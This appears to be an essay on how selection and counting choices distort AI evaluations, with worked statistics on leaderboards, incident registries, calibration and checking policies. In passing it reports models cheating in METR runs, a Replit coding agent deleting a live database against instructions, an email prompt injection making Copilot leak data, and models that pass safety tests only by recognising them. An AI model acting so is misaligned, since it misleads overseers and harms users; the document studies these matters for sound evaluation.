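Arena replied, correctly, that the two identical copies had scored the same within the margin of error, which was 27 points either way for one and about 20 for the other. With margins that wide, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time (calculated). But a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this chance variation. If every score had a margin of 27 points, the highest score among ten identical copies would be 21 points too high on average (calculated).

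Arena also objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues get about 18 points for 50 identical copies, but their approximation overestimates the gain. The exact average is 14, which is close to Arena's estimate.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree more about versions that really differ. Suppose ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 3,000 votes. The top-scoring version will score about 32 points above the average version, and about 29 of those points will reflect a true difference (calculated with the shrinkage formula). Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias that remains however many votes come in. Arena answers that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and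 that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. Arena is mostly right in this example, because the published model would win more votes than the other versions.

The ranking could still be unfair to a rival that submitted only one version. If the rival's versions were 10 points better on average and varied just as much, its single version would still usually rank below the weaker company's best of ten. Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could do this, because no academic group had done so.

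A model that wins more votes on Arena may also be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it taken from Arena. On difficult questions from Arena's users, the copy trained without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the 70% copy beat it 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the 70% copy scored slightly lower than the copy trained without Arena data, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Arena points out that an AI judge marked the answers to its users' questions, and that there were only 500 of these questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much votes on the site would rise.

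The release of Llama 4 is a clearer example. Meta put an "experimental" version on the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The organisers then added the version that people could download.

### What Arena has changed

Arena, formerly LMArena, shares an unreleased model's result privately with its developer and then removes the model, as it did under its earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*. But since at least September 2025, it has marked scores from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in (LMArena, 2025). If Arena counts only the new votes, this removes the error from picking a lucky score. If it adds them to the old votes, an equal number of new votes halves the error.

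The rules in Arena (2026) also deal with cases like Llama 4. A developer that puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to go further by publishing the score of every version and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. As of April 2026, Arena had adopted neither proposal, so the public still doesn't know how many versions a company tested privately before choosing the one that became a leading model.

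Models can also drop out of comparisons after their scores are public. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in them, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. This can distort the scores of the models that remain. In one simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If the site retires D before users start asking for the second kind, B's score includes its wins over D on the first kind but none of the losses it would have had on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the ranking of all four models. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

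### Which attempts count

A headline result can change a lot depending on which attempts are counted, even when none are hidden. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two in a run with a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts. If it had a 3% chance of solving each problem on each try, it would solve about two on average with one try at each problem, and about six with three tries (calculated). More attempts could therefore explain the higher count without any difference in ability.

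More attempts don't make a proof less valid, provided someone can check it. A mathematician who wants to know which problems are still open should use the total solved across all attempts. Someone deciding whether to pay for Astra to work on a new problem needs to know how many problems it solved on a fixed budget. If nobody can check the answers, extra attempts only produce more candidates, and the user has to guess which is right.

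METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied much more. They were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated. A model that succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 30 has a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

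A time horizon magnifies such differences. If a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the length of the tasks doubles, then adding 30 points at every length makes the horizon eight times as long (calculated). A customer who wants the work done properly should count cheating as failure. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Leaving out those runs is reasonable only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could have done honestly and tasks it couldn't.

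### Comparing first ideas with published papers

Selection can also make AI look worse than people. In 2026 Ziyu Chen, Yilun Zhao and Arman Cohan compared research ideas from language models with those in published papers. The models were much more likely to propose combining two existing lines of work, which the researchers took as a sign of narrow, generic thinking. Dahl (2026) objects that the study compared the models' first ideas with human ideas that had survived criticism from colleagues, failed trials, funding decisions and peer review. Such screening could remove many combinations, because they are easy to think of and weak ones are easy to reject.

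For example, suppose that 60% of scientists' first ideas are combinations, and that 5% of these and 30% of other ideas are published. Only 20% of published ideas would then be combinations. A model that proposed combinations 60% of the time would seem to propose them three times as often as scientists do, although the real rates were the same. If researchers knew the publication rates, they could correct for this by dividing each kind's share of published ideas by its publication rate. Nobody knows those rates, because rejected ideas leave few traces.

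Dahl proposes giving scientists the same background material as the models and asking for their first ideas, or studying rejected papers and unfunded proposals. He doesn't claim that scientists' first ideas are like those of the models. If scientists still propose fewer combinations, the case for a real difference between them and the models will be stronger.

Another comparison probably makes the models look better than it should, because it leaves out human ideas that were never written up. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for questions taken from recent preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Every model proposed that something has no effect less often than the scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the literature, since scientists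 often leave negative results unpublished. But the human hypotheses came only from projects that scientists had chosen to write up. If scientists also abandon projects that find no effect, their original ideas would include more such hypotheses than the preprints do, and the real difference would be larger than the measured one.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI agent completes 300 tasks without a failure. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the clean record therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate of 1%. More generally, the highest failure rate p that a clean record of n tasks leaves open satisfies

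(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the agent's failure rate is 1%, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 tasks (calculated).

The 1% is an upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. If the user first considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after the clean record he should expect a 25% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 tasks (calculated). That risk may be acceptable for drafting letters but not for paying invoices.

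The limit doubles if people notice only half of the failures:

| Tasks without a known failure | Highest likely failure rate, if people notice every failure | Highest likely failure rate, if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble future ones. Success on three hundred nearly identical invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle one in a foreign currency. And the rule assumes that nobody picked the agent out of a larger group for its clean record.

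A clean record may also be due to the people who check the agent's work. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the expected loss from each decision as

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average loss when harm occurs.

The second factor depends on how much the system can do before someone stops it. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks, and staff catch 98% of these in time. Harm then occurs in only 0.1% of tasks, so the company has a 74% chance of completing 300 tasks without harm (calculated). If managers see that record and stop the checks, harm will become fifty times as common. They should look instead at the number of mistakes staff caught, which would be about 15.

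### Why lists of incidents have no denominator

Lists of known failures leave out the successes. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a mistake in a software update reactivated old code. From the loss, they infer that the update process had about a 98% chance of failing. But they chose the case because it was a disaster. If the firm had made 500 updates and only this one had failed, the failure rate would have been 0.2%, and the loss would have been the same.

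*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but they found no customers harmed this way.

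A list of publicly reported failures by AI agents is not enough to calculate a failure rate, just as a list of an adviser's mistakes is not enough to judge him. The curators would also need to know how many tasks agents had carried out and how many failures never became public. A company may keep a failure quiet to protect its reputation, while security researchers have good reason to publish what they find.

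Even the share of records that involve real harm depends mainly on who reported them:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack on a system in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with equally few cases of harm, the share would have fallen to about 24% (calculated), although agents would have been no safer. Kumar and colleagues also found real harm in 24% of the records in which a generative AI system had itself acted. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raised this share to 40%.

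The same problem affects the figures on autonomy. In that smaller group, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% of those on agents that need a person's approval. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these figures can't show it, because only two of the records on agents that need approval are attacks in use or failures without an attacker, the two kinds that usually involve harm.

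The registry is more useful for showing what can go wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests in which an attacker always triggers the failure. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database unprompted.

### Models that pass the same test

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous fault, and a safety test catches 80 of them without rejecting any sound models. The developer discards those 80, leaving 20 faulty models among the remaining 920. Whether running the test again would help depends on why it missed the 20. It may have missed them by chance, as a guard who searches only some bags might miss a knife, or it may be unable to detect their fault, as a metal detector can't detect a ceramic knife.

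| Times each model has taken the test | Faulty models left, if misses are random | Faulty models left, if the test is blind to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | about 1 | 20 |

If the test can't detect those 20, running it a hundred more times won't remove any of them. Similarly, more rounds of selection in Denrell's simulation didn't expose lucky firms when their luck never changed. The 20 could include a model that behaves well only when it recognises the test. A different test that detected half of the 20 would help more than any number of repeats of the first.

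If a second run of the test catches nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the run would also catch nothing if the first had caught every faulty model. The developer might then claim that its models had passed twice, even though the second pass added no evidence that they were free of the remaining fault.

The first pass is still good evidence because the test catches most faulty models. Of all the models tested, 10% were faulty, compared with only 2.2% of those that passed (calculated). If the test caught only 5 of the 100 faulty models, 9.5% of the models that passed would be faulty, and passing would be almost worthless as evidence. A buyer who hears that a model has passed a safety test should therefore ask how often models with known faults have failed it.

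Passing is weaker evidence if the developer retrains the models that fail instead of discarding them. Suppose retraining fixes 60 of the 80 that failed, but teaches the other 20 only to pass the test. All 1,000 models would then pass, and 40 of them, or 4%, would be faulty. That is almost twice the faulty share if the developer had discarded the failures.

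## Running your own test and deciding how far to rely

Degrees, reputations and published benchmark scores all come from tests that someone else designed. A client who expects to ask an adviser or an AI system many similar questions can run his own test, which replaces most of these proxies with a short track record.

### Designing the test

The test questions should resemble the ones the client will face, and he must be able to find out the answers. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, which compares experts with statistical forecasts, used questions closely related to the ones that mattered, with answers the researchers already knew or would learn during the study. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* preferred questions whose answers would become known only after the experts had replied. Nobody can look up such answers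 beforehand, and an AI system can't have memorised them in training. A client in a hurry can use old cases from his own files, provided they have never been public.

Someone running his own test should draw the questions at random from his real work, because the ones that come to mind may be unusual. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing test tasks for AI agents. Random samples give unbiased estimates of the success rate, but spreading the sample across different kinds of task was the most accurate method on five of ten benchmarks. In one example, testing on 100 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. This was closer than usual, since a random sample of 100 would typically be off by about three points (calculated).

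Finding a system's weaknesses requires a different sample of tasks. When Asgari and colleagues had other AI models pick the tasks that looked hardest, 53% of those tasks exposed failures, compared with 27% of tasks picked at random. A client who tested the system only on hard tasks would learn more about what goes wrong but would underestimate how often the system succeeds.

Before the test, the client should write down what counts as correct, how he will treat refusals, and what result would persuade him to rely on the adviser. Answers need to be specific enough to score, such as "a 70% chance that we sell fewer than 500 units in March" rather than "sales may soften". With an AI system, he should also fix the version, the instructions and the number of attempts. He then has to record every result, because dropping questions afterwards that seem unfair would again leave him with a selected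 record.

Anyone running a test also needs a simple baseline to compare the results with, such as last year's figure or the most common answer. If 95% of a firm's invoices are genuine, a system that approves all of them is right 95% of the time, so 95% accuracy is no evidence that a fraud detector works.

### The Brier score

If an adviser gives probabilities, the client can measure their accuracy with the *Brier score*. For each yes-or-no question, the client squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averages the results over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

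Suppose two advisers are both right 70% of the time, but one always claims to be 90% sure and the other 70% sure. Their expected scores (calculated) are

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

The overconfident adviser does no better than someone who says 50% every time, although he picks the right answer far more often. More generally, an adviser who is right with probability p and says q has an expected score of

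p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is the penalty for poor calibration. It is smallest when the adviser says exactly what he believes, so he has nothing to gain by exaggerating.

A third adviser might know which of his answers are less reliable. He might be 90% confident on half of the questions and get 90% of those right, and be 50% confident on the rest and get half of those right. He would also be right 70% of the time overall, but he would score 0.17. He is the most useful of the three because the client knows when to trust him.

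Short tests can still rank people wrongly. If two advisers give the same answers and are right 70% of the time, the one who claims to be 90% sure of each answer should score worse than the one who claims 70%. But in a test of 20 questions, they will make three mistakes or fewer about 11% of the time (calculated), and the overconfident adviser will then score better. The only way to reduce this risk is to ask more questions, just as it takes 150 calls to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

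### Cooke's method of weighting experts

A client with several advisers can use their test results to weight their opinions. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which risk analysts have applied to volcanoes, melting ice sheets and food poisoning. The test questions ask for quantities, and the expert answers each one with three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value below her lowest number, nine between her lowest and middle numbers, nine between her middle and highest, and one above her highest.

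Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the method compares the real counts with these. With N questions, it calculates

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p),

where s is the share of true values that landed in each of the four intervals and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is then roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83. One with 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges missed eight values out of 20, scores 0.006 (calculated).

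The method multiplies this score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. Without the cut-off, the first expert in the example would get about 70 times the weight of the second, even if the second gave ranges twice as informative.

Most experts do badly on the calibration test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions before estimating patients' risk of death. Only two were well calibrated, and together they received 93% of the weight. Both were surgical residents still in training, so choosing experts by seniority would not have identified them. However, 14 questions provide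 weak evidence for giving the other seven participants only 7% of the weight.

Whether weighting beats a plain average is more disputed. Weighting did better in 44 of 45 early comparisons, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these used Cooke's own measure of success and the same questions that had set the weights. When Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and predicted it from the rest, weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two larger analyses by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng differed on whether weighting had a significant advantage.

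Cooke replies that leaving out one question biases the test against weighting experts by their record. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the tester scores that forecast against the missing tail.

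Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Weighting beat plain averaging in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. But success was still judged by Cooke's own measure, and the weighted forecasts scored higher on the held-out questions because they were about twice as informative, even though they were less well calibrated than the plain averages. A client who mostly fears surprises may reasonably prefer the average. In one study, on San Diego, weighting did worse than averaging no matter how many questions were used to set the weights.

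Other critics doubt the weights themselves. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's point that the weights are uncertain too, a problem that equal weighting avoids. Calleo himself objects that the method treats test questions as independent when they often share a cause, so a single unexpected recession can make a well-calibrated expert look badly calibrated. He estimates that 18 to 21 questions in three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

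The method also works on AI systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used it to combine the answers of several language models and got the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. Simple averaging did nearly as well when all the models were strong, but much less well when unreliable ones were added. This suggests that, as a shortcut, a client with three or four advisers could drop anyone who clearly does worse than the baseline and average the others' answers.

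### What people infer from a few answers

Few users of AI systems are this careful. Most ask a few questions and form an impression from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such impressions, using models that are now long out of date. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

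For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's minds about how it would do on the other. From the survey, the researchers predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Some revisions were mistaken. For example, people who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

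Vafa and colleagues then asked how well these beliefs would guide people in using eight models. If people used a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, their beliefs guided them best with GPT-4, the most capable model. If mistakes were so serious that people wanted to be 99% sure, their beliefs guided them worst with GPT-4, because it had made them overconfident. The second result is weaker than it sounds, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program trained on the survey had predicted the beliefs.

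People also expect an AI system that does well in one subject to do well in others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the people. Participants who never saw the real scores estimated that the AI got 3.0 more questions right than they did, and the other person only 0.8 more. Even those who saw the scores after every set expected the AI's results in different topics to be more alike than a person's. After 16 sets, their estimates still didn't match the AI's real strengths and weaknesses.

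If people think this way, an AI system that fails at something easy should lose their trust quickly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success.

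More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid about the same whether they had seen errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) or hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant.

This result need not contradict the earlier findings, because the experiments tested different things. Participants in the survey saw a single answer and had to guess about another question, often in another subject. Those in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts at the same kind of task, in order of difficulty, so they could see where the tool failed. The new diagrams also included both easy and hard ones, so someone who had learned the pattern perfectly might bid less on the easy ones, more on the hard ones, and the same on average.

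Easy errors may still affect what people believe, since participants' stated expectations of AI fell more after errors on easy diagrams, even though their bids did not. The result for bids is also too imprecise to rule out a difference of about three cents (calculated), which would be half the effect of going from one error to five.

Participants may have reacted too weakly to the number of errors. If the ten attempts were typical, it would have been worth bidding up to $0.45 after one error but only up to $0.25 after five (calculated), a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by 6 cents. Some of the gap may reflect participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

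A few trial questions give users some idea of how often a system fails, but are a poor guide to which kinds of work it fails at. Users therefore need to test each kind of work separately, and not treat success at one kind as evidence about another.

### Longer explanations

An AI system usually explains its answer, and users take the explanation as a sign of quality. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge from the explanation alone how likely a model's answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would be more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers would favor the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so these probabilities contained useful information that the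 explanations didn't convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement of how sure the model was. The players who preferred Word Scramble advice with more suggestions made much the same mistake. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider tendency to confuse polished style with reliability.

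The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and some were told not to look anything up. An engineer can follow an explanation of a bridge design and find the flaw in it, so a longer explanation may help her. The models were also old. Still, people's judgements became more accurate when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. A client can ask any adviser for a probability, then score both the probability and the answer.

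### When to check an answer

A test gives the client an error rate, which he can use to decide how far to rely on the answers. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose a system makes an error in 2% of tasks, and each error costs $10,000. The expected loss is $200 per task, so a $50 check is worth paying for. The client would need an error rate below 0.5% to justify skipping the check. By the rule of three, it takes about 600 tasks without an error to be reasonably sure of that.

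The rule assumes that the check catches every error in time to prevent the whole loss. A check that caught only a fifth of errors would save $40 on average, less than it costs. The rule also assumes that the client knows the error rate for this kind of task and cares only about his average costs.

Sometimes nobody can check the answer, and the client has to decide whether to act on it at all. If acting on a right answer gains him G and acting on a wrong one loses him L, he should act only when the chance that it is right is above

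L / (G + L).

If a mistake costs nine times as much as a correct answer gains, he needs to be more than 90% sure.

**Shared errors.** Suppose the system with the 2% error rate handles 100 cases. If its errors are independent, the client can expect about two errors and will almost never see more than six. If one fault affects either every case or none, the expected loss is still $20,000, but the client now has a 2% chance of losing $1 million. A single $50 check would then reveal the fault, but a second opinion from the same system would not. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that hospitals and public agencies may all buy the same system and fail together.

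If the client notices only half of the errors, a recorded error rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which is high enough to justify the $50 check. He can discover the missed errors only by checking answers that look fine, so it makes sense to check a few at random even when a check isn't justified under the rule.

**Irreversible errors.** Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a check costs $1,500. The expected loss is only $1,000, so by the expected-loss rule the check isn't worth buying. Skipping it is sensible for an insurer with thousands of such cases, but not for a family firm that would go bankrupt if the loss occurred. The firm should pay for the check or find a way to make the action reversible, for example by keeping a backup or releasing money in stages.

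### A planning consultant

Suppose a developer buys land before he knows whether the city will let him build on it. He gains $40,000 if the city approves and loses $60,000 if it refuses. A consultant with 20 years' experience and excellent references offers to estimate the chance of approval for $1,000 a site.

The developer picks 40 pending applications at random from the city's public register, all made by other builders, and pays her to give a probability for each. They agree in advance that only an approval within six months counts. The city usually approves 75% of such applications, so his baseline is to say 75% every time. Six months later, he has these results:

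| Her estimate | Applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 70% | 10 | 8 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 |

Her Brier score is 0.12, against 0.19 for the baseline. If she were no better than the baseline, she would do this well only about 3% of the time, calculated on the assumption that the decisions are independent. The same officials decide all the applications, so the decisions are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

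By the formula above, the developer should buy when the chance of approval is more than 60%. If he had used only the baseline, he would have bought all 40 sites and made $600,000. If he had followed the consultant, he would have avoided the ten she rated at 30% and made $900,000, before paying her $40,000.

He can also decide when to check her estimates. Suppose the city's planners will review a draft application for $4,000 and can spot any that would fail. The expected loss from a refusal is $3,000 on a site she rates at 95%, so he skips the review, and $18,000 on a site she rates at 70%, so he pays for it.

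The test measured her ability and calibration when she had nothing to gain from either answer. If she would earn design fees on the sites he buys, she has a reason to rate those sites too highly. He should give the design work to someone else and keep scoring her estimates for his own sites.

### An AI system that reads contracts

Suppose a company's supplier contracts each renew for another year unless the company cancels by a certain date. Missing a date costs about $10,000, and a clerk can check a date for $50. An AI system with high benchmark scores can find the dates. When a manager tries it on five contracts, it gets every date right and explains its answers at length.

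The manager has learned very little from this, so the company tests the system on its own old contracts, whose dates two clerks have already agreed on. About 10% of its contracts have later amendments, which may change the date, so it tests those separately. It keeps the version and instructions the same throughout, allows one attempt per contract and counts a missing answer as an error. It compares the results with those of a simple program that picks the first date after the word "renewal".

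| Type of contract | Number tested | Errors by the simple program | Errors by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 60 | 1 |
| Amended | 100 | 45 | 8 |

The AI system easily beats the baseline on both. On standard contracts, one error in 1,000 leaves open a true rate of up to about 0.47% (calculated by the same 95% standard as the rule of three), just under the 0.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. On amended contracts, the expected loss is $800 each, so the company should check them all. For the next 1,000 contracts, of which 900 are standard, the expected costs (calculated, assuming that clerks catch every error) are:

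| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of missed dates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $89,000 | $89,000 |
| Check everything | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Check only amended contracts | $5,000 | $9,000 | $14,000 |

If the company had looked only at the average error rate, 0.89%, it would have checked everything.

A missed date may also go unnoticed for months, and an update could make the system misread one date format in many contracts at once. The company therefore repeats the test after every update and checks 20 random standard contracts a month. A monthly sample would include at least one affected contract 99% of the time if a new fault affected a fifth of the contracts, but only 33% of the time if it affected 2%. The monthly checks cost $12,000 a year, so if 1,000 contracts come in each year, the total is still about half the cost of checking everything.

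The test measures only how well the system reads dates. If the company also lets it send cancellation letters, a mistake could end a contract that the company needs, and the system might write to suppliers without being asked. The company could start by giving the system no access to email and having it draft letters for a clerk to send. It could also log anything the system tries to do beyond drafting.
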